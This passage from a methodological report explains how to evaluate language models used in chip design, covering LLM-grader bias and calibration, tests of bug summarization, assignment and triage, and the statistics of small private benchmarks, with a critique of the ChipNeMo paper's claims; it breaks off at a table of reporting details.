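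Asking the same grader several times is less useful. Mahmud had three models judge each module five times and took the majority vote, but the five votes were identical for 93% to 94% of the modules, and accuracy didn't rise.

Irrelevant text can also change a grader's verdict. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had graders choose the better of two pieces of code. Adding a distraction to the prompt cut a GPT-based grader's accuracy on the same unit tests from 77.5% to 62.5%. Generated scripts often contain comments, and a confident one might have a similar effect. A tester could check for this by grading some scripts with and without their comments.

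### When the grader is also a contestant

Gemini 2.5 Pro graded both its own scripts and its competitors'. Any bias toward its own scripts would have narrowed iScript's lead, so it can't explain why iScript came first. Such bias could have helped Gemini stay ahead of Claude, but Gemini accepted a smaller share of its own valid first attempts than of Claude's.

The engineers' sample is too small to settle whether the grader accepts some of Gemini's wrong scripts. If each model's share of the sample matched its share of the valid scripts, about 24 of the 100 scripts came from Gemini, and perhaps 13 of those were wrong. A grader that accepted a fifth of Gemini's wrong scripts would still have about a one in eighteen chance of rejecting all 13.

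Research on self-preference is divided. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that each of eight models ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) think that most such results have another cause. A grader that couldn't solve a problem may be unable to tell good answers from bad ones, and so will sometimes pick its own bad answer by chance. When they replaced the grader's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, the grader preferred the replacement nearly as often. This effect accounted for an average of about 90% of the measured self-preference.

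Either way, a grader is least reliable on tasks it can't do itself. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined programming tasks where the grader's own program was wrong and the competitor's was right. Larger models chose their own program in roughly 50% to 75% of these cases. This is a concern for iScript-Bench because its grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved only 15% of the tasks on the first attempt, by its own verdicts. However, it had the reference scripts when grading, which makes grading much easier than writing.

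Testers should hide each script's author from the grader. In an experiment from *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models rated selections of story elements. Their preference for their own selections disappeared when they didn't know the source. Labeling a selection as the grader's own raised its score, even when the label was false.

Testers can also repeat the grading with a model from another vendor. *CodeAlignBench* (2025) used both Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 as graders and found the ranking fairly consistent, though close results shifted. On one group of JavaScript tasks, Sonnet 4 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 1.3 points with GPT-5 as the grader and by 8.6 points with itself as the grader. On the matching Java tasks, Sonnet 4 trailed Gemini under its own grading but led under GPT-5's.

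### Calibrating a grader on a private sample

A company can measure its grader's errors on a sample of scripts whose correct verdicts it knows. If it has even one licence, it can get these verdicts by running the scripts in the tool, which gives better evidence than reading them. Otherwise, two engineers can judge each script separately, without seeing the grader's verdict. The sample should include scripts from every model in the comparison and some that failed the syntax check.

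It should also include scripts that test particular weaknesses. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026) describes a chip design test whose developers checked their grading program with reference solutions, empty submissions and submissions with planted faults. Checking a model grader also requires correct alternative solutions. Suppose the request is to report the ten slowest paths that end in block A.

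| Script in the sample | Right verdict | Weakness it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the same ten paths with different commands | accept | too much weight on the reference |
| Reports five paths | reject | overlooked arguments |
| Reports paths that start in block A | reject | overlooked meaning of an option |
| Contains only a comment that the report is complete | reject | influence of comments |

Planted errors tend to be easier to spot than real ones. On 42 designs for which Mahmud had both kinds, the 12 models together missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. *SynthTools* (2025) reports that a grader of simulated tool responses reached 97% accuracy and accepted no wrong responses, but many of its tests were deliberate mismatches, which may have been easier to catch than real errors. Planted errors are useful for finding a grader's weaknesses, but to estimate how often it accepts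 wrong scripts, a company should test it on scripts that models got wrong on their own.

With those estimates, it can correct the grader's pass rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical testing. Sensitivity is the share of correct scripts that the grader accepts (the same as recall), and specificity is the share of wrong scripts that it rejects:

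$$\text{corrected pass rate} = \frac{\text{graded pass rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

The grader accepted 22 of iScript's 69 valid first attempts, or 31.9%. In the engineers' sample, the grader's sensitivity is 0.929 and its specificity is 1. Correcting for these raises the rate to 34.3% of valid scripts, and from 19.0% to 20.4% of all tasks. But the sample is also consistent with a specificity of 0.94, which would lower the rate to about 17.7% of all tasks, so the uncertainty about the grader is larger than the correction.

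More labelled scripts reduce this uncertainty, but a weak grader requires many of them. Lee and colleagues give the example of a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 that passes 30% of a very large test set. Narrowing the 95% confidence interval to less than ten percentage points takes about 200 labelled examples, half correct and half wrong. They suggest starting with ten of each and then labelling more of whichever kind adds most to the uncertainty.

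The same correction may not suit every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a grader's quality by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect grader. On a set of biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. In the same study, applying one model's calibration to both could make the worse model appear better with high confidence. A company comparing two script-writing models therefore needs a labelled sample from each, at least until it has established that the grader's error rates are the same for both.

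Mahmud advises settling disagreements between different models by simulation, and a company with some tool time can apply a similar method to scripts. Two graders from different vendors judge every script, and the company runs the ones they disagree on. It should also run a few they agree on, because both graders may have missed the same wrong argument.

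## Testing bug summaries, assignment and triage

Language models can help with bugs in six ways, and a company needs a separate test for each. A model that summarizes a long bug report well may still suggest the wrong engineer for it. For most of these tests, the bug database or the code history can supply reference answers. But these records can mislead a tester, because engineers kept them to finish a chip rather than to test a model.

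| Job | A correct output | Possible reference answer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing a report and its comments | gives the important facts without changing any | an expert's list of facts | the list may predate the latest comments |
| Suggesting an assignee | names someone who can take the next step | the person who fixed the bug | that person may just have been free |
| Finding duplicates | finds an earlier report of the same fault | reports closed as duplicates | engineers don't link every duplicate |
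| Grouping failed test runs | puts runs with the same cause together | runs that pass again after the same fix | the fix may expose a second bug in a run |
| Ranking urgency | puts the most urgent bugs first | the final priority | many reports may keep the default priority |
| Locating the cause | names the faulty module, file or line | the final code change | the change may contain other edits or only work around the fault |

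A tester also has to restore each report to its state before the triage decision by removing every comment, link and field that people added afterwards. A closed report often ends with a comment such as "fixed in the fetch unit", which reveals the cause and probably the assignee.

### ChipNeMo's bug test

Liu and colleagues tested summaries and assignment on 30 bugs. They chose bugs with long comment histories or other material that makes a quick summary hard for a person. Many of these reports were too long for the models' context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once). ChipNeMo's training used a window of 4,096 tokens. The team therefore built each summary in stages:

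1. A program replaces long path names with short aliases, so that the model can recognize a path wherever it occurs without reading all of it.
2. The program splits the report into chunks that fit the window, and the model summarizes each chunk.
3. The program joins these summaries. If the result is still too long, it splits the text again and the model summarizes the new chunks.
4. Once everything fits, the model writes the final summary.

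Each model wrote a technical summary and a managerial summary, then suggested who should take on the task. People rated all three outputs from 1 to 7. All the models worked in stages. GPT-4 had a second run, in which a version with a 32,000-token context window read each bug whole.

| Model | Assignment | Technical summary | Managerial summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6.00 | 6.30 | 6.25 |
| GPT-4, whole bugs | 5.78 | 6.14 | 6.45 |
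| ChipNeMo-70B-Steerᴳ | 5.45 | 5.00 | 5.35 |
| ChipNeMo-70B-SFT | 5.45 | 4.50 | 5.15 |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 5.00 | 4.35 | 4.95 |
| LLaMA2-70B-Steerᴳ | 4.73 | 4.95 | 5.35 |
| ChipNeMo-70B-Steer | 4.27 | 5.05 | 5.25 |

GPT-4 scored highest on all three tasks. ChipNeMo-70B-Steer, the version in the paper's main comparisons, came last on assignment, below even LLaMA2-70B-Chat, which had no chip training. It was trained on the experts' examples, including some on assignment, yet Steerᴳ, which wasn't trained on them, scored 1.18 points higher. The examples alone can't explain this, because the SFT version was also trained on them and scored as well as Steerᴳ. SteerLM's quality ratings may not have suited the experts' examples, which is the explanation Liu and colleagues gave for the chatbot. The difference may also be due to chance, since the three ChipNeMo averages for assignment are consistent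 with as few as 11 ratings per model.

Liu and colleagues list ChipNeMo ratings above 5 for both summaries and assignment among their findings, but no version of ChipNeMo fully meets that description. Steerᴳ comes closest, with exactly 5.00 for technical summaries, while Steer is rated well below 5 for assignment.

They conclude from GPT-4's second run that summarizing in stages hardly affects quality. The ratings support this, since reading whole bugs raised one score and lowered two, each by about 0.2. But a rating may not reveal what a staged summary has lost. Suppose comment 3 identifies the memory controller as the cause and comment 40 rules it out. If the two are in different chunks, the summary of the first chunk will still name the memory controller as the cause. If the model doesn't correct this in the final summary, a rater who skims the thread won't notice.

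Choi, Noh and colleagues, in *A Large Language Model-Based Framework for Enhancing Integrated Regression*, describe the same risk for a Samsung system that summarizes simulation logs in chunks. They accepted it because the errors in their logs were mostly unrelated. The risk is greater for bug reports, where people reply to one another's comments. Newer models can read most threads whole, but a company that still summarizes in stages should test on some bugs in which a late comment overturns an early one.

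Merritt reported that the bug tool was popular at NVIDIA. But engineers who use a summary to avoid reading a thread seldom find out what it got wrong, so the tool's popularity isn't good evidence of its accuracy.

### Scoring a summary claim by claim

The ChipNeMo paper prints one bug with its summaries, the request described earlier to measure how much current certain blocks draw in a finished chip. The engineer writes that if the data can be broken down by module, "that will help." The matching sentence in the technical summary is fluent and keeps the right details, but it turns the engineer's wish into a requirement, since the data now "needs to be broken down per module".

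A 7-point rating would probably not register this, whereas a check of each fact does.

| Fact in the report | In the technical summary |
|---|---|
| Measure the current of the blocks in the finished chip | correct |
| Compare it with the estimates made before manufacture | correct |
| Measure at five levels of activity | correct |
| Measure at a low and a high voltage | correct |
| Isolate the blocks' current as far as possible | missing |
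| Enable only the logic that the measurement needs | correct |
| A breakdown by module would help | changed into a requirement |
| The chip has six modules | correct |

The two measures from the chatbot test, faithfulness and completeness, work here too, with the bug report in place of the retrieved passages:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{correct claims}}{\text{all claims in the summary}} = \frac{6}{7}$$

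$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{facts reported correctly}}{\text{all facts on the list}} = \frac{6}{8}$$

These scores weight all errors equally, although a wrong requirement can do far more harm than a missing detail. An engineer who reads only this summary might spend days arranging separate measurements of six modules. A tester should therefore separately count serious errors, those that change what somebody has to do, who has to do it or by when. Marking the essential facts before seeing any summary helps, because omissions can seem unimportant in a well-written one.

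The managerial summary correctly reports that User A asks whether the request also applies to future chips, that User B expects it will, and that User A then asks for a list of needs with timelines and priorities. But it doesn't mention that User B has not yet replied, which is probably what a manager most needs to know. It also leaves out the severity and the priority. The summary is faithful but would score low on completeness against a list of facts drawn up for managers, so each kind of summary needs its own list.

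Comparing claims takes longer than giving a rating. A model can do some of the grading if the company first checks its grades against people's, as with scripts. Some of the trial summaries should contain small changes of meaning, such as "is the cause" instead of "may be the cause", because a grader that only checks for matching topics will miss them.

### Assignees, duplicates and urgency

For the same bug, the model suggested User B as the assignee. This is right if the assignee is the person who has to act next, because User A was waiting for User B's list, but probably wrong if it is the person who will make the measurements. A rating of 4 or 5 doesn't show which meaning the raters used, so a company should define "assignee" first and then score each suggestion as right or wrong.

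A test of bug assignment is fairer if it accepts anyone on the team that could have handled the bug, and separately counts how often the model names the person who fixed it. The person who fixed the bug may not have been the best choice, because the best-qualified engineer may have been on leave. A designer may also have changed one line of RTL after a verification engineer had spent a week finding the bug.

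The model should also have to beat a simple rule, such as naming whoever fixed the most bugs in that module over the past year. If one engineer handles 40% of a module's bugs, always naming that engineer is right 40% of the time, without using any information from the reports. When a model routes reports automatically, as ChipNeMo now does at NVIDIA, the company can also count how often each report is reassigned before it reaches the right person.

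Recent chip studies focus on finding and repairing faults, and there is much less evidence on detecting duplicate reports and judging urgency. To test duplicate detection, a company can take reports that engineers closed as duplicates and measure how often the model lists the earlier report among its first five results. The search must cover only reports that existed when the duplicate was filed. The test also needs reports of new bugs, because even a low rate of false matches can produce many errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports are duplicates. A model that finds 80 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 900 produces 125 matches, of which 45 are wrong. That may be acceptable for suggestions, but if the system closes reports automatically, it will close 45 reports of separate bugs by mistake.

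Some of those 45 may be real duplicates that nobody linked. An engineer should review a sample of the apparent false matches before the tester counts them against the model.

The priority field is a weak reference for urgency. NVIDIA's example has the priority "5-Normal", which could be somebody's judgment or the default, and priorities change as the manufacturing date approaches. The time a bug took to fix is also a weak reference, because engineers fix bugs sooner when somebody has marked them urgent. A company could instead have two project leads independently rank the same 20 open bugs by urgency. The leads' agreement with each other indicates how much agreement to expect from a model. The company should also count separately the bugs that both leads rank near the top and the model ranks near the bottom.

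### Grouping failed test runs

After a change to the RTL, engineers may rerun hundreds or thousands of tests, and a single bug can make dozens of them fail. *A Novel Fast Regression*, by Chung, Cha and colleagues, describes how Samsung and Cadence automated this work on three production designs. Even a reduced set of tests used to take engineers four to eight hours per round, much of it spent reading logs and managing reruns. The new system groups failures by their logs and reruns one test from each group while recording the signals, which cut the volume of reruns by about 90%. It uses older machine-learning methods rather than a language model, but a language model that groups failures would need to be evaluated in the same way.

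The usual way to score groups is to look at pairs of runs. Precision is the share of pairs the system grouped together that have the same cause, and recall is the share of same-cause pairs that it grouped together. Suppose ten runs failed, eight because of bug A and two because of bug B.

| Grouping | Precision | Recall | F1 | Bugs covered by a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten runs in one group | 64% | 100% | 0.78 | 1 of 2 |
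| Bug A in two groups of four, bug B in its own group | 100% | 45% | 0.62 | 2 of 2 |

The single group gets the better F1 score, but the system reruns only one test from it and so misses one of the bugs. The other grouping needs only two more reruns. For a system that picks one test per group, the share of bugs covered, reported with the number of reruns, is more useful than F1.

A tester can find out which runs share a cause by applying each fix separately and seeing which runs pass again. Some will still fail because the fix lets the test continue until it reaches a second bug. Those runs belong to both groups, so the scoring has to allow for more than one cause per run.

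Samsung's log system uses a language model, Mistral-7B, to summarize the error messages from each log, and stores the summaries in a database that groups similar errors. Choi and colleagues report that the system reduced an average log of 184 MB to a summary of 232 bytes in about five seconds. Nearly all of that reduction came from the program that extracts the error messages for the model. Its output was only about 290 bytes, which the model shortened by about a fifth.

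The results for these summaries cover size and speed, but not whether the summaries or the groups were correct. The team noticed that removing numbers and special characters beforehand sometimes distorted the errors. A test of such a system should therefore include failures that have different causes but whose messages differ only in a number, such as an address or lane number.

### Locating the cause

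*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between locating faulty code, explaining how it causes the failure, and repairing it. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. The survey reports that a model called LiK located 93.4% of faults at the first attempt. When GPT-3.5 was given those locations, its repair rate rose from 40.4% to 58.9%, which still left about four in ten bugs unrepaired.

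A location score also depends on how precise the answer has to be. In *VCDiag*, Luu, Jasper and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to name the faulty module from recorded signals. On a processor with 12 candidate modules, the best classifier ranked the right one first in 77% of cases and in its top three in 94%. Three random guesses would include the right module 25% of the time. On an encryption block with seven candidates, the top-three score was 97%, compared with 43% for three random guesses. These classifiers aren't language models either. Luu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini only to plant the bugs, in one module at a time, and left cases with several faulty modules for later work.

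Real bugs are harder because the failure often appears far from its cause. *HWE-Bench* (Cui, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 417 real bugs from six open-source hardware projects, each with a description and the complete code. For one bug in a small processor, the simulation log pointed to the controller and the agents kept editing it, but the fault was in the fetch stage, which passed on the wrong instruction data. In one project, over 40% of the bugs concerned configuration or integration, where the symptom often points to the wrong module. The best agent repaired only 62.5% of that project's bugs, although the project had the smallest codebase of the six.

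The final code change can be a misleading reference even when the repair works. Cui and colleagues measured the share of an agent's changed files that also appeared in the developers' fix.

| Model | Bugs repaired | Changed files that were also in the developers' fix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.1% | 92.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.7% | 91.6% |

GPT-5.4 repaired the most bugs of the seven models but had the lowest share of files matching those the developers changed. Cui and colleagues found that its extra files were mostly related ones, such as generated copies, test code and configuration files. A tester who used the file score to measure fault location would therefore rank the most successful model last. A better method would be to have an engineer mark the edit in each fix that removed the cause, and to score only whether the model found that place.

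Requiring an exact match with the developers' code causes a similar problem. *VeriDebug* (2025) reports that its model fixed 64.7% of bugs at the first attempt, but Zheng and colleagues note that a fix counted only if it matched the reference line exactly. An equally good fix written differently would have counted as a failure.

Evaluators should count false alarms separately. MARVEL, a system described by Zheng and colleagues, searches chip designs for security faults. It reported 51 findings, of which 19 were vulnerabilities, 14 were warnings and 18 were hallucinations. Even if every warning was worth reading, an engineer would have wasted time on more than a third of the findings.

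### Checking the explanation

Engineers often want an explanation they can check before anyone changes the code. In *Towards LLM-based Root Cause Analysis of Hardware Design Failures*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had four models explain 34 mostly simple bugs, five times each. The researchers answered four yes-or-no questions about each explanation: whether it identified the right concept, was free of errors, was relevant, and was correct and complete, which required the true cause and a way to fix it.

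In one bug, an adder combined two carry signals with AND instead of OR. DeepSeek R1 identified the error and explained why either carry should be enough. GPT-3.5 wrote a confident paragraph about an unrelated problem, a signal with two conflicting sources.

OpenAI's o3-mini gave at least one correct and complete explanation for each of the 15 bugs that appeared in simulation, so its pass@5 was 100%. But only 86.7% of its individual explanations were correct and complete, and this is the rate that applies to an engineer who reads just one. Retrieval from textbooks and tool guides raised that rate to 92.0%, but it also made the models much more likely to ignore an instruction not to give code.

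*FVDebug* (2025) describes an NVIDIA system that ranks several possible causes of a failure by confidence and gives evidence for each. It works on failures in formal verification, where a tool proves that a design can violate a required property. In the paper's example, a circuit should signal a valid result when its counter reaches 3 but doesn't. The leading explanation, with 48.5% confidence, is that another condition blocks the signal, and the system's report quotes the line of code responsible. A company can test such percentages by checking whether about half of the explanations with roughly 50% confidence are right.

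On 38 failures, a model grader gave FVDebug's explanations a quality score of 95.6%. But FVDebug's first fix worked for only 71.1% of the failures, and at least one of its five fixes worked for 86.8%. Some explanations may have been right without leading to a working fix, or the grader may have scored them too high. Having engineers check the explanations behind the failed fixes would help show which happened.

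Besides providing test items, old bug records can help with diagnosis. GROVE, another system in the survey by Zheng and colleagues, stores lessons from solved bugs along with the conditions under which they apply. With these lessons, Meta's Llama 3.3 repaired 84.7% of the test bugs on the first attempt, compared with 72.7% without them. The test bugs came from different modules than the stored cases, so the system couldn't look up an old fix for the same module.

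Other failures come from the design tools. In *EDA-Debugger*, presented at the ISQED conference in 2025, Li, Wong and colleagues built a group of agents that read tool logs, retrieve documentation and suggest solutions. On 20 typical problems with open-source EDA tools, the system improved issue resolution by 50% and the average score by 20.1% compared with GPT-4 alone. A 50% improvement could mean six solved problems instead of four, or 18 instead of 12. A company comparing such systems should ask for the number solved, since that determines how often an engineer still has to step in.

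Some of the evidence has to come from outside chip design. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis mainly in software, found that some systems describe a cause in words while others name a component or suggest a remedy. Their scores are therefore hard to compare. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) compares two configurations of a language-model system for nightly test failures at Westermo, which makes network devices. A failure there may come from a wrong setting, a timeout or an interaction between components, so the evidence can be spread over the logs of several devices. A chip company's test should likewise include some failures that no single log explains.

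### Public data for hardware triage

No public dataset seems to cover all of hardware triage, including original reports, comments, assignees, duplicates and priorities. The available data is mainly for locating and repairing faults. HWE-Bench links bug descriptions to working fixes, but a language model rewrote the descriptions to make them complete and remove hints, so they are tidier than real reports. Luu and colleagues published their recorded signals with the name of the faulty module, and Qiu and colleagues published their 34 bugs. *Large Language Models and Attention-Based AI for Hardware Design and Security* (2025) also lists FixBench-RTL, which pairs faulty and corrected RTL with bug descriptions and testbenches.

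Researchers could build a triage set from the GitHub discussions of the open-source projects behind HWE-Bench. They would have to check for contamination, because current models were probably trained on many of those discussions, including the comments that contain the answers.

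## How much a small private test can show

On ChipNeMo's 27 medium Tcl tasks, ChipNeMo-70B-Steer scored 56% (15 tasks) and GPT-4 scored 52% (14 tasks). If the engineers had written a different 27 tasks of the same kind, GPT-4 could easily have scored higher. This variation, called sampling error, affects most private tests because an expert has to write and check every item, and few companies can spare experts for hundreds of them.

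### The margin of error on a score

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated tests, 95% of such ranges would contain the model's true success rate. The textbook method takes the measured success rate and adds and subtracts about two standard errors (the typical size of the sampling error). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 tests of 3 to 100 questions and found this method unreliable. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the interval has zero width, even though 20 correct answers don't prove that the model never fails.

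One of the methods they recommend instead is the Wilson interval. For a score p̂ on n tasks, it runs between

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With retrieval, ChipNeMo-70B-Steer solved 23 of the 27 medium Tcl tasks, so p̂ is 0.852:

$$\frac{0.852 + 0.071 \pm 1.96 \times 0.0774}{1.142} = 0.675 \text{ to } 0.941$$

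So the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about two thirds to well over nine tenths. The table repeats this calculation for other script tests, using solved-task counts worked out from the published percentages.

| Model and test | Solved | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChipNeMo with retrieval, Tcl medium | 23 of 27 | 85% | 67.5% to 94% |
| ChipNeMo with retrieval, Tcl easy | about 595 of 708 | 84% | 81% to 87% |
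| ChipNeMo with retrieval, Python easy | about 112 of 146 | 77% | 69% to 83% |
| ChipNeMo with retrieval, Python medium | 10 of 28 | 36% | 21% to 54% |
| GPT-4, Python medium | 0 of 28 | 0% | 0% to 12% |

The two Tcl scores are almost equal, but the medium one is far less certain. The same formula works for a chatbot's hit rate or a grader's recall. In an example from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026), a recall of 88% measured on 30 items has an interval of 72% to 96%.

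The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, and the 708 easy tasks may not be. Suppose they cover 118 commands with six tasks each, and the model gets either all six right or all six wrong for each command. The test then has only 118 independent results, and the interval widens to about 76% to 89%. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for such groups was also unreliable on small tests, and that only a Bayesian method designed for grouped questions worked at every size they tried.

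The interval also assumes that the tasks resemble a random sample of what engineers will ask. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. A company that reruns the same 27 tasks after every model update to check whether anything broke needs only the accuracy on those tasks. To decide whether engineers can rely on the model, it needs the accuracy on all similar tasks, which is more uncertain. Neither figure applies to a different kind of task. The easy Tcl tasks need one to four lines of code, so the narrow interval around 84% doesn't apply to long scripts.

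### Comparing two models on the same tasks

When two models attempt the same tasks, a tester should compare them task by task, because tasks that are hard or easy for every model reveal little about which model is better. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired comparison, and Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) measures the benefit. On the public set of 164 Python exercises from Chen and colleagues' paper, two models that score around 50% must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference between their averages to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A paired comparison lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per exercise lowers it to between 2 and 4.

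Averaging over repeated attempts helps because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Wang found that this variation usually adds more uncertainty to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. Repeating a task also takes only computing time, whereas adding a new one takes experts' time. But more repeats can't show how a model would do on tasks outside the set.

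Wang also gives a rule of thumb for a single answer per task. The standard error of the difference between two models is often about the same as that of one model's score:

$$\text{standard error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 27 tasks and scores near 50%, the standard error is 9.6 percentage points. To rule out chance, a company would need to see a difference of about 19 points between two models, or a little over five tasks. It would take about 600 tasks for a measured difference of 4 points, like the one between ChipNeMo-70B-Steer and GPT-4, to be large enough to rule out chance. If the true difference were 4 points, the company would need about 1,200 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

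Larger differences between models can be detected with far fewer tasks. With retrieval, ChipNeMo solved 23 of the medium Tcl tasks, nine more than GPT-4. Liu and colleagues don't report which tasks each model solved, but the totals limit how much the two sets could overlap, and the table shows the two extremes. The last column gives the chance of such a lopsided split if each model were equally likely to win any task on which they differ.

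| Overlap between the models | Only ChipNeMo solved | Only GPT-4 solved | Chance of such a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChipNeMo solved everything GPT-4 did | 9 | 0 | 0.4% |
| As little overlap as possible | 13 | 4 | 4.9% |

Even in the second case, luck is an unlikely explanation. But only ChipNeMo had retrieval, so the result favours one complete set-up over another. If one model solves six tasks that the other fails, and the other solves none that the first fails, the difference is significant at the 5% level. A few dozen private tasks can therefore show that a general model lacks knowledge of a company's library, but they can't rank two models that both have fairly good knowledge of it.

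The more pairs a company compares, the more often luck will produce a difference. The ChipNeMo paper gives script results for seven set-ups, which makes 21 pairs. If all seven were equally good, a 5% threshold would produce about one false difference per test on average. *evalci* (2026) reanalyzed a public ranking of models with a correction for this problem and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

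Other sources of uncertainty are easy to leave out. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. A company can get some idea of how much these sources affect its own results by rewording the instructions, rerunning the test and checking whether the same model still scores highest.

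### Human ratings

ChipNeMo's scores for the chatbot and the bug summaries are averages of people's ratings. The paper doesn't report how many people rated each answer, whether they knew which model had written it, or how well they agreed.

Even the number of ratings is unclear. GPT-4's managerial summaries averaged 6.25, which can't come from one whole-number rating for each of the 30 bugs, because the ratings would have to add up to 187.5. All 12 averages for summaries written in stages are multiples of 0.05, as they would be with 20 ratings per model. Two ratings per bug, or 60 in all, could also produce these averages, but only a third of the possible averages of 60 ratings are multiples of 0.05, so it is very unlikely that all 12 would be by chance.

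If each model received 20 ratings, ChipNeMo-70B-Steer's lead over Steerᴳ on technical summaries (5.05 against 5.00) is one extra point on one summary. Six of the seven assignment averages are consistent with 11 ratings per model, and the seventh, for GPT-4 reading whole bugs, is consistent with nine. With so few ratings, the 1.18-point gap between Steerᴳ and Steer would be distinguishable from chance only if the per-bug differences in their ratings had a standard deviation below about 1.8 points. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a statistics program for small tests that gives no intervals or significance tests for fewer than 15 items.

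Some raters are stricter than others. Suppose Ana scores three answers 6, 5 and 3, and Ben scores them 5, 4 and 2. They rank the answers the same way, but if Ana rates mostly ChipNeMo's answers and Ben mostly GPT-4's, the difference in strictness will raise ChipNeMo's average by up to a point relative to GPT-4's. Each rater should therefore rate every model's answer to a given question, in random order.

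The raters also shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, particularly when colleagues built one of the models. Removing the names may not be enough, because the models' answers differ in length and layout. A tester can ask the raters afterwards to guess which model wrote each answer. If they guess right much more often than chance, the ratings weren't blind.

To measure agreement, at least two people have to rate some of the same answers independently. For a 7-point scale, the tester can use a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which treats a 6 against a 7 as a small disagreement and a 1 against a 7 as a large one. Low agreement often means that the instructions were vague. If they didn't explain how to rate a correct but incomplete answer, one engineer may have given it a 3 and another a 6.

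High agreement doesn't prove that the ratings are fair, since two engineers who both like long answers will agree even as they overrate a wordy model. Arawjo found a related problem in simulations of model graders. If researchers run significance tests directly on the grader's ratings, the risk of finding a false difference is highest when the grader's agreement with people is between 0.80 and 0.90, which is usually described as almost perfect. A small, steady preference for one model is enough to cause this, because a consistent grader makes the resulting gap look reliable.

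Averages can also hide the answers that matter most:

| Chatbot | Ratings of six answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 |
| B | 7, 7, 7, 7, 1, 1 | 5.0 |

A company might prefer either chatbot, but it should know that a third of B's answers were useless. Beside the average, it can report the share of answers rated 6 or 7 and the share rated 1 or 2. An average also gives every step on the scale equal weight, although an answer that moves from 1 to 2 may still be useless, while one that moves from 4 to 5 may become safe to use. The company can avoid this problem simply by counting the questions on which each model received the higher rating. Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also accounts for the size of the differences.

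### ChipNeMo's three headline claims

In their summary, Liu and colleagues report that experts rated the chatbot 6.0 out of 7, that more than 70% of simple scripts were correct, and that experts rated bug summaries and suggested assignees above 5 out of 7. The detailed results show that no single model achieved all three. The table compares the two SteerLM versions of ChipNeMo-70B.

| Claim | Steerᴳ, without the experts' examples | Steer, with them |
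|---|---|---|
| Chatbot rating of 6.0 | 6.02 on retrieval hits, 5.68 on all questions | 5.58 on retrieval hits, 5.26 on all questions |
| More than 70% on simple scripts | 19% (Python) and 29% (Tcl) without retrieval, no result with it | 77% (Python) and 84% (Tcl) with retrieval |
| Ratings above 5 for bugs | technical 5.00, managerial 5.35, assignment 5.45 | technical 5.05, managerial 5.25, assignment 4.27 |

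An engineer can't know in advance whether the search will succeed, so 5.68 is a better estimate than 6.0 of how well the Steerᴳ chatbot would perform. The script scores are based on five attempts per task, and the interval around the Python score with retrieval has a lower end of 69%. For bugs, no version of ChipNeMo was rated above 5 on all three outputs.

The tests therefore don't show that any single set-up reaches all three results. Steerᴳ might have passed 70% on simple scripts if the team had tested it with retrieval. A company could also sensibly use a different version for each task, but it would have to run several large models, and the team should state this alongside its claims.

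Picking the best version for each task also tends to inflate the scores. Suppose four versions would each solve half of all possible tasks, and their results are independent. On a test of 27 tasks, the best of the four will score about 60% on average, by luck. The effect is smaller for related models, which succeed and fail on many of the same tasks. To avoid it, a company can choose the version using half of its test items and report that version's score on the other half.

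Readers also need to know which edition of the paper a number comes from. In the first edition, the team tested smaller models and claimed 7.4 out of 10 for the chatbot, more than 50% for scripts, and 4 to 5 out of 7 for bugs. By the final edition, the team had changed the chatbot scale from 10 points to 7 and the bug test from 40 bugs to 30, so the difference between the two sets of claims doesn't measure progress.

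### What to report

Most of these problems would disappear if companies reported a few more details. The table shows how much of this the ChipNeMo paper includes.

| Detail | In the ChipNeMo paper |
|---|---|
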